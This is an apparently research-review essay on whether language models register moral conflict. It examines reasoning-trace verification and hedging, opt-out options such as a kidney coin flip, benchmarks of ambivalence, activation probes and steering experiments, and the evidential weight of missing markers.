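Van Nuenen and Sachdeva looked for signs of deliberation in 9,831 traces from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B (an open reasoning model from Alibaba) on the Reddit disputes described earlier. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label each trace for what they call verification. This covers re-examining a first impression ("Wait, am I being too harsh?"), correcting an error, making the best case for the person the model ends up blaming, and checking that a standard applies equally to both sides.

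By Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's main count, 45.8 percent of traces contained verification, which was associated with unstable verdicts. Each post appeared in three prompt formats. Verdicts agreed across formats 37.9 percent of the time when all three traces contained verification, and 76.2 percent of the time when none did. Models also agreed with one another much less on posts that prompted a lot of verification (24.6 percent against 81.7 percent). They conclude that ambiguity in the dispute, rather than a habit peculiar to one model, triggers verification.

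Part of their evidence is that when one model verified on a post, the others did too 85.2 percent of the time. That would be strong clustering if the models verified in 45.8 percent of traces, as the main text reports, but the appendix puts the rate at 85.6 percent. If the appendix is right, 85.2 percent is about what one would expect by chance. The association between verification and disagreement is less vulnerable to this problem, because a high base rate would not by itself make verification more common on contested posts.

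A model that verifies its verdict, for example by asking whether it has been too harsh, may still keep it, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not count how often verdicts changed after verification. Their appendix does separate strong verification, which could plausibly have changed the model's direction, from weak verification, which only looked like a second thought. Strong verification appeared in 28.4 percent of traces and weak verification in 57.1 percent. If those labels are accurate, reversals probably occurred in fewer than three traces in ten.

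The appendix also reports that 58.3 percent of traces showed early commitment, meaning that the model leaned towards a verdict in the first third of its analysis, before giving both sides balanced consideration. The appendix's figures imply that at least 44 percent of traces contained both early commitment and some form of verification. Reversals could occur in these traces, but the model could equally have decided early and checked its verdict only superficially.

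| Model | Early commitment | Strong verification | Weak verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51.2% | 50.0% | 35.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.1% | 21.5% | 64.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 68.4% | 14.0% | 72.0% |

Of the three reasoning models, QwQ-32B most often committed to a verdict early and least often verified it strongly. It was also the least stable when the researchers changed the wording or format of a post. Yet its traces were full of phrases like "but wait", so counting those phrases would have made it look like the most thoughtful.

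It is also difficult to find where a model commits to a verdict, because many traces begin with a long summary of the story. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva searched for the first words that expressed a verdict, only 8.9 percent of traces had such words in the first 15 percent of the text. When they excluded the summary and searched the first third of the remaining text, the figure rose to 58.2 percent. A researcher who counted from the start of the trace would conclude that models almost always postpone judgment.

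Models were only slightly less sensitive to how a question was put with reasoning than without it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave the same verdict in all three formats on 69.2 percent of posts with reasoning and 67.8 percent without it. For DeepSeek, the figures were 61.3 percent for the reasoning model R1 and 58.6 percent for its counterpart V3. One might expect larger gains if models often reversed hasty first verdicts.

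### When verdicts and reasons disagree

A trace is unreliable evidence of a reversal if the model's reasons don't match its decision. Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, asked 16 models to agree or disagree with proposals about 14 dilemmas. Human coders read a sample of the responses and found that the reasons contradicted the stated decision in 13 percent of them. For instance, a model might disagree that "the hospital should not override the refusal" and then defend the patient's right to refuse.

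A response whose explanation contradicts its verdict could look like a reversal, but the model might instead have lost track of the word "not". Elkins and Chun worded the same proposals positively and negatively, and the four smallest models appeared to endorse the action 24 percent of the time when the proposal said "should" and 77 percent when it said "should not". The agree-or-disagree format exaggerates endorsement, but the swing is too large to ignore. The reasoning version of Grok 4.1 was 57 percent less sensitive to these changes in framing than the version without reasoning, so when turning on reasoning changes a verdict, the model may sometimes be correcting a misreading rather than resolving a moral conflict.

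Madur instead checked whether reasons matched labels by searching the traces for terms associated with each framework, such as "categorical imperative". For DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen, the framework with the most such terms matched the model's own label in at least 90 percent of traces. The match was 58 percent for GPT-5.5 and 24 percent for Claude, but only 25 of Claude's 286 traces contained any of the terms. Claude tended to paraphrase moral ideas, and its developer exposed only short, summary-like text. Even a perfect match would show only that the model used the same vocabulary in its reasoning and its label.

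### Backtracking on questions with correct answers

*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (Cui and Ye, 2026) studies a small model of an unusual kind, which reasons by passing its internal state through the same layers repeatedly, without writing anything down. Its developers trained it to stop after varying numbers of passes, so the researchers could follow its decision by reading off the answer it would give at every step.

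Cui and Ye gave the model 260 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When asked what starfish are classified as, the model first favoured "fish" and then moved to "echinoderm", the correct answer. Cui and Ye counted a case as backtracking if one answer led for at least three steps in a row, then another led for at least three and became the final answer. This happened in 32 percent of cases. The abandoned answer was the wrong option closest in meaning to the question 72 percent of the time, compared with about a third expected if it were one of the three wrong options at random. The model was more accurate in cases with backtracking than in those without, although the new answer was correct only 52 percent of the time.

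The pattern looks like a quick association followed by a more careful answer, but the evidence comes from one small model answering factual and logical questions. A moral dilemma also has no correct answer against which to judge whether a reversal was an improvement. Cui and Ye's closest comparison to a dilemma is a version of the questions with the correct option removed, and there the model's probabilities stayed spread across the choices to the end. A model of this kind facing the trolley case might favour "no" for several steps and then settle on "yes", or it might stay close to an even split. Competing considerations could produce either result, but only the first would be a reversal.

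## Hedging and refusal to choose

Someone torn over the trolley case may say that pulling the lever is "probably" right, or that they can't decide, without ever reversing a verdict. When researchers let people opt out of a dilemma, they do so more often if its considerations conflict. Language models seldom opt out when given that option. They do hedge and sometimes withhold a verdict, but how often depends heavily on the model and the prompt.

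### Four kinds of non-committal answer

A model that doesn't answer the trolley case with a plain "yes" or "no" may be doing one of four things, and some of them are much better evidence of conflict than others.

| Kind of answer | What it might look like | Could it express conflict? |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged wording | "Pulling the lever is perhaps justified" | Yes, but the doubt may be about facts, such as whether the lever works, or the hedge may be a habit |
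| Indecision | The model picks "undecided" from a list that also offers "yes" and "no" | Yes, the most directly of the four, though indifference or missing information could lead to the same choice |
| Policy refusal | "I can't make moral decisions for people" | Hardly, because the reason given concerns the model's role and would apply equally to an easy case |
| Balanced survey | A paragraph for each side and no conclusion | Only weakly, because a writer with a firm view can describe both sides |

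A refusal to choose can mean little. Himmelreich traced refusals to the wording of his question, and GPT-4o approved of the sacrifice almost every time once he changed it.

### When people opt out

Most experiments on sacrificial dilemmas force a choice, so they can't record indecision. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer let participants skip. In one of their experiments, 1,013 people each judged 24 cases. In half of the cases, the norm and the consequences supported opposite answers. After each case, participants rated from 1 to 7 how torn they felt between acting and not acting. Their ratings were about two points higher when the norm and the consequences conflicted, and the odds of skipping roughly doubled with each extra point.

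The researchers also told half the participants that answering was better than skipping, and that people skip at most 10 percent of the time when undecided. They told the other half that skipping was better than answering mistakenly, and that people skip at least 25 percent of the time. On the cases with a conflict, 2 percent of responses were skips in the first group and 13 percent in the second. Yet the conflict made both groups feel more torn by nearly the same amount (1.99 and 2.20 points). People who rarely skip may therefore feel just as conflicted as people who often do.

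The encouraging instruction raised skipping by only about one percentage point on the cases without a conflict. It made people more willing to express a conflict but did not make them skip indiscriminately.

A skip can also be unrelated to conflict. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer's statistical model allows for both skips that come from an unresolved conflict and skips by people influenced by neither the norm nor the consequences. Response times in a further experiment fit this distinction. Skips took longer on cases with a conflict than on cases without one. There, skips tended to be the quickest responses, although this estimate was imprecise.

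### Offering models a coin to flip

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) gave nine language models the kind of choice that McElfresh and colleagues had given people. Two patients needed the same kidney, and the model knew only their ages, how much they drank and how many dependants they had. It could choose either patient or "Flip a coin". Each model went through the same 14 choices 60 times and could see its earlier answers.

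People flipped the coin significantly more often than the models, most of which almost never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku flipped it more often than the other models, but still much less often than people.

The coin is an imperfect measure of indecision, because it gives both patients an equal chance. Someone who firmly believes that nobody should rank patients would choose it without hesitation. People chose it at fairly similar rates across the 14 choices, including the nine in which the patients differed in only one respect, such as age (18 or 32). A belief in equal treatment would explain this better than difficulty weighing age, drinking and dependants against each other.

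Dickerson and colleagues also replaced the coin with four other options, one at a time: "Both patients deserve the kidney", "Neither patient deserves the kidney", "Both patients are too similar" and "I need more information". These wordings could help separate the causes of an even split. "Too similar" suggests indifference and "more information" suggests missing facts, while "both deserve" is closer to two strong competing claims. The models rarely chose any of these options, though the wording changed how often Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash opted out.

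The few coin flips from other models aren't clearly a sign of conflict either. When the researchers hid the earlier answers, Gemini 1.5 Pro always flipped the coin on two of the choices, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B always did so on one. In each of these choices, the patients differed only in how much they drank, so the heavier drinker had no advantage to offset the drinking. The models may have objected to penalising drinkers, a conflict the researchers had not built in. At a temperature of 2, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 flipped the coin almost every time, but much of their output at that setting was gibberish.

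Training can make models opt out more. Dickerson and colleagues trained four open models on the choices of 132 people, using the first 30 of the 40 choices each person had made with the coin available. None of the models flipped the coin before training, but afterwards they did so in a substantial share of their answers. They also predicted each person's last ten choices more accurately, and the best model, Qwen-3-14B, improved from 45 to 66 percent.

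But the models often flipped the coin at the wrong time. More than 60 percent of their flips were on choices where the person had picked a patient, and they missed more than 75 percent of the flips that people made. These figures are a little unfair to the models, which did not know whose choice they were predicting. People disagree about when to flip, so even a model that knew what share of them would flip on each choice would often be wrong about individuals. Even so, while 3,960 examples were enough to make the models opt out often when they never had before, there is no good evidence that they learned which choices people find hard.

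### Recognising someone else's ambivalence

The ambivalent cases in a benchmark of high-stakes dilemmas test whether a model can recognise that somebody else is ambivalent. GPT-5 was right on 24.06 percent of them and Claude 4 Sonnet on 51.01 percent. These scores don't show that models are bad at leaving a question open themselves.

*CLASH* (Lee, Kwon et al., 2025) collects 345 long dilemmas written by people, in areas such as medicine, business and journalism, and pairs each with 11 descriptions of a "Character A" with different values. In one dilemma, a bank employee must either debit a customer's account without consent or let a colleague lose her job. The model has to judge whether Character A would find the action acceptable and answer "Yes", "No" or "Ambiguous". One description per dilemma has the character endorse both sides equally, so the right answer is "Ambiguous". GPT-5 gave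 that answer in 83 of these 345 cases.

The table compares those cases with ones in which the character sees merit in both sides but favours one. It shows the percentage of correct answers, and random guessing would score about 33% in either column.

| Model | Character endorses both sides equally ("Ambiguous" is right) | Character favours one side ("Yes" or "No" is right) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-123B | 62.9 | 85.2 |
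| Claude 4 Sonnet | 51.0 | 95.2 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 92.7 |
| GPT-5 | 24.1 | 95.4 |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 12.5 | 97.0 |

A model could get every ambivalent case right without having any conflict of its own, just as a reader can tell that a character in a novel is torn without sharing the feeling, and a model with a serious conflict could get them all wrong.

Despite its low scores, GPT-5 can evidently distinguish a character with competing values from one without them. Lee and colleagues also asked whether acting on the character's preference would be mentally or emotionally uncomfortable. GPT-5 correctly answered "yes" 98.6 percent of the time when the character favoured one side but had competing values, and "no" 96.4 percent of the time when the character wholeheartedly endorsed one side. Its below-chance score of 24 percent therefore probably reflects a strong tendency to give definite answers.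 The same tendency could hide indecision when a model faces a dilemma itself, as in the kidney experiment.

### Hedges that disappear before the answer

In CLASH, some models hedged in their reasoning but gave definite answers. On the bank dilemma, Qwen3-32B wrote that "maybe the answer is no" and that the character might see the debit as a necessary evil. It then answered "No", although the character endorsed both sides equally. Lee and colleagues found the same mismatch in DeepSeek 3.1, but the wording of Claude 4 Sonnet's reasoning generally matched its answers.

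Van Nuenen and Sachdeva counted hedges, such as "seems", "might", "perhaps", "probably" and "unclear", in models' reasoning about the Reddit disputes and in the explanations that followed. QwQ-32B hedged the most, with 3.91 hedges per 100 words of its reasoning trace, or about 14 in a trace of average length.

| Model | Drop in hedging from trace to explanation |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 34% |
| QwQ-32B | 31% |
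| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3% |

A researcher who read only the explanations would therefore see about a third less hedging from DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B than their traces contained. The models may leave out doubts when they write for a reader, or they may have settled those doubts while reasoning, much as people sound surer once they have made up their minds.

The counts also do not separate doubt about the verdict from doubt about the facts. "She may have been tired" contains a hedge, but the hedge concerns why someone behaved badly, and a model could write it while being sure who was to blame. The results for QwQ-32B are another reason to interpret the counts cautiously, because it was also the model that most often committed to a verdict early.

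For the explanations, van Nuenen and Sachdeva also used a measure that includes confident words such as "clearly" and "definitely":

net stance = 100 × (confident words − hedges) / total words.

They compared this score before and after rewriting each dispute. Retelling the story in the third person changed more verdicts (27.3 percent) than any of their other rewrites and also raised the score the most. The explanations became slightly more assertive, though they should have become more tentative if models hedge more when their verdicts are less stable. The increase was only 0.082, about one marker in every 1,200 words, so it is better evidence that hedging barely responded to the rewriting than that third-person stories make models confident.

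### Answers without a verdict

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also gave four models the posts with no instructions. On the unaltered posts, 21.0 percent of the replies contained no verdict, although every narrator wanted to know who was at fault. For the same disputes, the figure was 0.2 percent when the prompt asked for an explanation and then a verdict, and 2.0 percent when those instructions were moved into a system prompt, a separate message that sets the model's task.

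The 21 percent figure is probably too high, because GPT-4.1-mini sorted the replies and classified too many as giving no verdict. In a check on 59 replies, it put 40 percent in that category, while two human raters put 15 and 19 percent there. If it overcounted by the same factor throughout, the true figure would be about 8 to 10 percent. That correction is rough, because the sample for the check was chosen to include many ambiguous replies.

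The category also mixes different kinds of answer. The researchers told GPT-4.1-mini to use it for any reply that offered only advice or a summary, and gave the example of a reply that declined to judge right and wrong and then suggested ways to communicate. Policy refusals, balanced surveys and ordinary advice all count as having no verdict, so the figure doesn't measure how often a model was undecided.

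Tact may explain some of these replies. The narrator alone was blamed in 38.2 percent of replies when the prompt asked for a verdict and then an explanation, but in 9.2 percent when it gave no instructions. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva describe the uninstructed replies as mostly supportive, with practical advice. A model that has learned not to criticise the person it is talking to might withhold a verdict it would give if asked to act as a judge.

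### House style or conflict

Post-training may teach each model its own way of handling sensitive questions, including when to soften a judgment and when to decline to give one. If so, hedging should vary with the topic and format of the request, regardless of whether the considerations in a dilemma conflict.

The evidence that format matters is strong. Removing the instructions raised the rate of missing verdicts at least severalfold, even after the rough correction. The differences between models also fit, since Claude kept nearly all of its hedges in the explanation while DeepSeek and QwQ-32B dropped about a third. But in van Nuenen and Sachdeva's traces, the format of the request made little difference to hedging. House style may therefore affect what a model writes for the user more than how it reasons.

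There is much less evidence about post-training, because none of these studies compared a model before and after it. The kidney experiment comes closest, and it shows that training on examples can quickly change how often a model opts out. The studies also do not directly test whether hedging depends on the topic. House style could change between releases, too. The newest models in these studies, GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet, came out in 2025, and developers have since released several generations of successors.

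A large effect of format does not rule out conflict. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer's participants skipped about six times as often when the instructions encouraged it, but their skips still tracked conflict, rising by 11 points on the cases with a conflict and by one point on the others. An experimenter could give models the same two instructions, along with the original trolley case and the swapped version. If a model's indecision were only a matter of style, the encouragement should raise skipping about equally on both versions. If the model were sensitive to the conflict, skipping should rise mainly on the original, as it did for people on the cases with a conflict.

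## Competing moral considerations inside the network

A model's confidence, hedging and length of reasoning can be observed from outside, but each can have causes other than competing moral considerations. If a rule against killing and a concern for lives do compete inside a model, its activations, the numbers its layers compute as it reads, should contain a separate signal for each. In three models, answers were less consistent when two such signals disagreed. But later checks by the same researchers suggest that the signals partly reflected the wording of the scenarios, and there is little evidence that opposed signals determine a model's verdict on a dilemma.

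### How a probe works

The smallest model in Reblitz-Richardson's study of moral knowledge computes 2,048 activations per token at each of its 16 layers. To find out whether they contain some piece of information, such as whether a sentence is about harm, a researcher collects sentences for which the answer is known. The researcher runs each one through the model, records the activations and trains a probe to predict the answer from them. A typical probe takes a weighted sum and converts it to a probability:

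P = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

Here h stands for the activations, w for the weights and b for a constant. Training adjusts w and b until the predictions fit the known answers. For example, if the activations were 2 and 1, the weights 1.5 and −0.5, and the constant −1, the sum would be 1.5 and P about 0.82. The weights also define the direction in which changing the activations raises the probe's prediction fastest.

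If a probe does well on new sentences, the information is readable from the activations, but the model does not necessarily use it. For example, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe for grammatical tense that was always right at its best layer, but tense rarely matters to whether an action was wrong. A probe may also have learned something else that correlates with the answer, such as a phrase common in sentences about harm. This happens easily because probes have so many parameters. Reblitz-Richardson fitted 2,049 of them to 64 sentences for each moral concern.

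To test whether a model uses a signal, researchers change the activations and watch the output. Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs, and ablation removes one. Any large disturbance can change an answer, so researchers need to compare the effect with that of random directions of the same size.

### Disagreement between two probes

In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan trained one probe for deontology and another for utilitarianism, using examples from ETHICS, a benchmark of short scenarios grouped by moral theory. A deontology item might give an excuse for not folding the towels, such as that they are itchy, and the probe predicts whether the excuse is acceptable. A utilitarianism item describes two situations, and the probe predicts which is more pleasant.

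The researchers then applied both probes to the same scenarios, using activations from a layer 90 percent of the way through the network. Each probe gives a probability, p_d for deontology or p_u for utilitarianism. Its confidence is the distance from 0.5, doubled so that it runs from 0 to 1:

c = 2 |p − 0.5|.

The conflict score multiplies the disagreement between the probes by the lower of their two confidences:

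C = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u).

The table shows how the score works, with invented probabilities.

| Case | p_d | p_u | Disagreement | Lower confidence | Conflict score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both probes confident, opposite answers | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| Utilitarianism probe unsure | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Both probes confident, same answer | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.04 |

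The multiplication keeps the score low when either probe's output is close to 0.5. If both outputs are on the same side of 0.5, the score can't exceed 0.125, so a higher score means they are on opposite sides.

Next, the researchers picked scenarios from the top and bottom quarters of the conflict scores. They sampled ten answers to each at a temperature of 1.2, and the choice entropy was higher on the high-conflict scenarios in all three models.

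| Model | Scenarios analysed | Correlation between conflict score and choice entropy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 62 | 0.362 | 0.12 to 0.56 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 200 | 0.290 | 0.16 to 0.41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62 | 0.317 | 0.07 to 0.53 |

Correlations of this size mean the score accounts for about a tenth of the variation in entropy (0.317² ≈ 0.10). This may be an overestimate, because leaving out the middle half of the scenarios tends to raise a correlation.

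The number of scenarios is also puzzling. For Mistral and Llama, the researchers started with 200 and kept the 62 from which they could extract valid choices. Yet they report that fewer than 5 percent of answers were unusable, which is fewer than 100 of the 2,000 per model. Even if a single unusable answer disqualified a scenario, at least 100 should have remained. The exclusions could matter because a model in conflict might well explain at length without choosing.

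The low-conflict group was not very stable either. When the researchers retrained Llama's probes on resampled data, the conflict scores correlated at about 0.76 between versions. But of the scenarios that fell into the bottom quarter in at least one of two versions, only about 29 percent did so in both.

### Follow-up checks on the probes

After submitting the paper, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan ran further checks that weakened their case. In one, they reworded the test scenarios without changing the meaning. A probe that had learned what makes an excuse acceptable should give similar predictions for both wordings, but the predictions correlated only weakly. The probes evidently relied in part on phrases typical of the benchmark. A high conflict score may therefore mean only that a scenario contains wording that makes the two probes disagree. The probes also seem unlikely to work on a trolley case,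 which resembles neither the excuses nor the pairs of situations.

The researchers also steered models along the probe directions. This shifted the models' preference between options A and B but did not make their ethical judgments more accurate. Accuracy should have improved if the directions carried moral considerations. The training labels are a likely reason it didn't. The utilitarianism probe learned to output 1 if the more pleasant situation was option A and 0 if it was option B, so it may have learned the option's position as much as a moral consideration.

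The same labels create a problem for the conflict score that the paper does not discuss. An output near 1 seems to mean "acceptable" from the deontology probe, but "A is more pleasant" from the utilitarianism probe. In the last row of the table of invented cases, the probes give 0.95 and 0.90. Swapping the two situations would turn the 0.90 into 0.10. If the deontology probe's output stayed the same, the conflict score would rise from 0.04 to 0.68, although the moral content would not have changed.

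Finally, the researchers had not controlled for difficulty, and a preliminary analysis suggested that difficulty might explain the correlation. They propose controlling for perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the model, and for the margin between the model's scores for the two answers. Perplexity is a sensible control, but controlling for the margin is too strict. Competing considerations would make answers vary by narrowing the margin, so this control could also remove the effect of a real conflict. Until these problems are resolved, the correlations are weak evidence that moral considerations compete.

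### Dilemmas and their moral components

Reblitz-Richardson's claim that models represent "moral tension itself" relies on the directions that probes define rather than on their predictions. The study uses Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that traces moral judgment to concerns about care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each foundation, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe to distinguish moral sentences from matched neutral ones. For each of the 15 pairs of foundations, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 20 dilemmas that set one against the other. Another 15 probes learned to distinguish these dilemmas from neutral sentences.

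Any two foundation directions define a plane. If a dilemma between care and authority were represented as nothing more than care plus authority, its direction would lie in the plane of those two. Reblitz-Richardson measured the overlap as

S = (length of the part of the dilemma direction that lies in the plane)².

Each direction has length 1, so S runs from 0 to 1. For a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, the table compares each dilemma's overlap with its own two foundations to its overlap with pairs of foundations unrelated to the dilemma.

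| | Own foundations | Mismatched foundations | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the layer where overlap peaks | 0.118 | 0.044 | 2.7 |
| Averaged over all layers | 0.091 | 0.039 | 2.3 |

The ratio of 2.7 is biased upward because it takes each dilemma at its best layer, as Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges. The average over all layers is a safer measure and still shows a clear difference. A larger model and one with a different architecture gave similar results. A random direction would give an overlap of about 0.001, so even the mismatched overlap is far above chance, probably because all the moral directions have something in common.

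An overlap of 0.118 leaves about 88 percent of the dilemma direction outside the plane, at an angle of roughly 70 degrees to it. The overlap is good evidence that these models represent which moral concerns a text involves. Reblitz-Richardson also suggests that much of the remaining 88 percent captures the conflict itself, including tension and the framing of a trade-off.

The study's foundation sentences are plain statements, whereas its dilemmas are little stories. In the full set of activations, foundation directions and dilemma directions form separate clusters, but the separation disappears when the analysis keeps only the dimensions that the foundations span. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the difference in style probably causes the separation. If so, style could also account for much of the 88 percent.

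It is hard to tell whether the dilemma probes detect conflict, because they compared dilemmas with neutral text and could succeed by recognising moral stories. Isolating conflict would require comparing dilemmas with stories in which the same two concerns support the same act. In the control for the nurse's dilemma, for instance, protocol would require the painkiller that spares the patient hours of agony.

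The other argument for tension is that the two foundations contribute almost equally within the plane (0.486 on average, where 0.5 is an exact balance). But the dilemma direction summarises the 16 training dilemmas of each type, so it could be balanced even if a model favoured care in half of them and authority in the other half. A sentence that mentions both agony and protocol might also activate both concerns, whichever one later determines the answer.

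The experiment cannot show that tension comes before a choice, because the model only reads and never chooses. In the painkiller example, the nurse has already given the drug. The study also averages the activations over every token, which discards any information about what the model represented first.

Reblitz-Richardson intervened on the single-foundation directions in a larger model. Removing a foundation's direction damaged text about that foundation more than text about the others, and adding the direction had the opposite effect. Reblitz-Richardson calls these experiments preliminary, and they did not include a comparison with random directions. They also did not change the dilemma directions, so they do not test whether a represented conflict affects a verdict.

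### Contradictions between factual sources

Researchers have better evidence that models register factual contradictions, mainly because a matched version without the contradiction is easier to make. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, gave models several passages that either contradicted or agreed with each other. They trained probes to tell the two versions apart and measured how often a probe ranked a randomly chosen conflicting case above a consistent one. For most of the six kinds of conflict, the figure exceeded 85 percent in the middle and later layers, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance.

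The probes detected contradictions about time early in the network, while contradictions that took several steps of reasoning to notice emerged in later layers. Of the six types, conflicts of perspective are the closest to a moral dilemma. For instance, one passage might defend identity checks on social media for safety while another opposes them for privacy. The signal for these conflicts peaked in the middle layers and then declined, which the researchers attribute to the model reconciling the viewpoints.

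*Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) reports that when a model's prompt conflicts with its training, early layers carry no sign of the conflict, and the model seems to choose which source to use after detecting it. To support "understanding before choice" in moral dilemmas, researchers would similarly need to find a signal of the conflict and a signal of the eventual verdict, and show that the conflict signal comes first.

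Even in factual cases, a model may detect a contradiction without using that information in its answer. Yang and colleagues found that models relied too heavily on whichever passage came first. Steering the activations towards an even mix of the passages raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on contradictions about time from 19.5 to 38.7 percent. This shows that the bias towards the first passage influences answers, but the intervention did not alter the conflict signal.

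### What a causal test would need

Shi (2026), in *Rule vs. Consequence*, asked language models whether actions were acceptable, sometimes mentioning a rule and sometimes the effects on those involved. Steering the models along the direction that separated the two kinds of question shifted their verdict scores, in one model about 2.3 times as much as steering along random directions did. But Shi interprets the direction as sensitivity to how a question is posed, and a keyword search identified the framing of newly written questions better than the probe did (75 percent versus 59 percent). Only ten pairs of questions put the rule in conflict with the consequences.

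Comparing a steering direction with a random one is also too weak a test. Xu and Sun (2026), in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*, built one steering direction for Kantian deontology and one for utilitarianism. Each was the difference between a model's activations when it was told to apply that theory and when it was asked only for a decision with reasons. They compared each direction with the other and scored every response for both theories.

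Telling the models which theory to apply raised that theory's score and lowered the other's, whereas steering moved both scores similarly. In two of the three models, the two theories' steering directions often produced the same new response, word for word. Xu and Sun found that the directions mostly encoded a general request to apply some ethical theory, and that only 5 to 8 percent of each one (measured by squared length) was specific to its theory. The method can work, because directions for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone had different effects.

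A test of moral conflict would also have to measure the model's verdict. Xu and Sun scored the model's reasoning, not its choices. *Where Paths Split* blocked the pathways associated with one theory and found more reasoning from the other, but it measured success by which theory the model named. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) comes closer, since its directions shifted trade-offs between values in one model. But it represents a conflict as the difference between two values. Like κ in Flanigan and Si's account, that difference shows which side is stronger but not how much is at stake on both.

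A better experiment would identify separate signals for the rule against killing and for the number of lives, using varied wordings and labels that answer the same question. It would then remove each signal on both the original trolley case and the swapped version. The table shows the expected results if the two considerations add together. It uses the probe formula with invented strengths: the rule contributes −1.5 in both versions, and the lives contribute +2 in the original and −2 in the swapped version.

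| Signal removed | Probability of "yes", original | Entropy, original | Probability of "yes", swapped | Entropy, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| Rule against killing | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.53 |
| Number of lives | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.18 | 0.69 |

Removing either signal makes the model more certain on the original version, because the signals oppose each other there, and less certain on the swapped version, because they support each other there. Removing a signal of difficulty might also make the model more certain on the original, but it should not make the model less certain on the swapped version. Removing a random direction of the same size, or one built in the same way for an unrelated moral concern, should not produce this pattern either.

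A failed removal would be harder to interpret. When Shi removed the directions that had shifted verdicts under steering, the removal had almost no selective effect, possibly because the network encodes the same information in several places. An experimenter might have to remove every copy before the verdict changed.

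## What missing markers show about intuition and deliberation

Some language models show no markers of conflict where people usually do. Llama3-8B's stated certainty was the same whether or not a dilemma contained a conflict, GPT-4o approved of the trolley sacrifice 99 percent of the time, and most models given the option to flip a coin almost never took it. These missing markers are weak evidence that the models lack the split between intuition and deliberation that psychologists attribute to people, because training and test formats can hide markers and the human split is less clear-cut than the comparison assumes.

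### The argument from missing markers

Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. If a system has separate intuitive and deliberative processes, they reach different answers on a high-conflict dilemma.
2. Two different answers produce measurable markers, such as lower confidence or a reversal.
3. The tests would have detected such markers in a language model.
4. The tests found none.

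The tests' null results apply only to particular models and markers. GPT-OSS-20B, for example, reversed its verdict on 17 percent of the approval scenarios when it reasoned.

Where a marker really is missing, its value as evidence depends on how often a system with the split would show it. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a split after a test finds no marker:

P(split | no marker) = P(no marker | split) × P(split) / P(no marker).

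The table uses invented numbers and starts from a 50 percent probability that the model has the split.

| A system with the split shows the marker | A system without it shows the marker | Probability of a split if the marker is missing | Probability of a split if the marker appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 10% | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| 30% of the time | 10% | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| 90% of the time | 80% | 0.33 | 0.53 |

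If a system with the split nearly always shows the marker and other systems rarely do, the marker's absence lowers the probability of a split from 0.50 to 0.10. If a system with the split shows the marker only 30 percent of the time, its absence lowers the probability only slightly. The last row describes a marker that systems without the split also tend to show, so finding it would be almost no evidence of a split.

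Several missing markers are stronger evidence than one, but only if they are missing for separate reasons. With the figures of 30 and 10 percent, five independent missing markers would lower the probability to 0.22. If a single cause removed all five, the probability would stay near 0.44. Training that rewards decisive answers could be such a cause, since it might raise confidence, shorten reasoning and discourage hedging.

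### What could hide a marker

Post-training could hide a drop in confidence by sharpening a model's answers. Suppose a base model gives its preferred answer with probability 0.6 on a high-conflict dilemma and 0.9 on the low-conflict version. If post-training multiplies the log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), by eight in both cases, the probabilities become 0.96 and almost exactly 1, and the gap shrinks from 30 points to four. A small sample of answers could easily miss a gap that narrow, even though the considerations still competed. There is little evidence that post-training does this on dilemmas, but the possibility makes a missing drop hard to interpret.

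A forced choice hides other markers of conflict. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) describes experiments in which models choose between an honest and a deceptive option, labelled A and B in random order. In one condition, the researchers read the probabilities of the two letters immediately after the scenario. These probabilities can show uncertainty between the options, but not hedging or indecision. If a prompt demands one word and the researcher records only that word, the record will not show the uncertainty either.

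Models may also have memorised the dilemma. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) addressed this problem for the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. The original questions and solutions were probably in the models' training data, so the study used 150 new questions. A model trained on hundreds of discussions of the trolley problem might likewise repeat a familiar verdict without deliberating.

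New wording only partly solves the problem, because models can learn the pattern behind a whole type of question. After seeing two solved examples, an older model, GPT-3-davinci-003, went from 2 to 92 percent correct on one type, which it could solve by repeating a number from the question.

Some companies also hide their models' full reasoning. When Madur compared models with reasoning off and on, OpenAI returned summaries of the reasoning and Anthropic returned text that resembled a summary. Only the DeepSeek and Qwen models, which ran on another company's servers, returned their reasoning in full. A summary may leave out reversals that appeared in the full reasoning.

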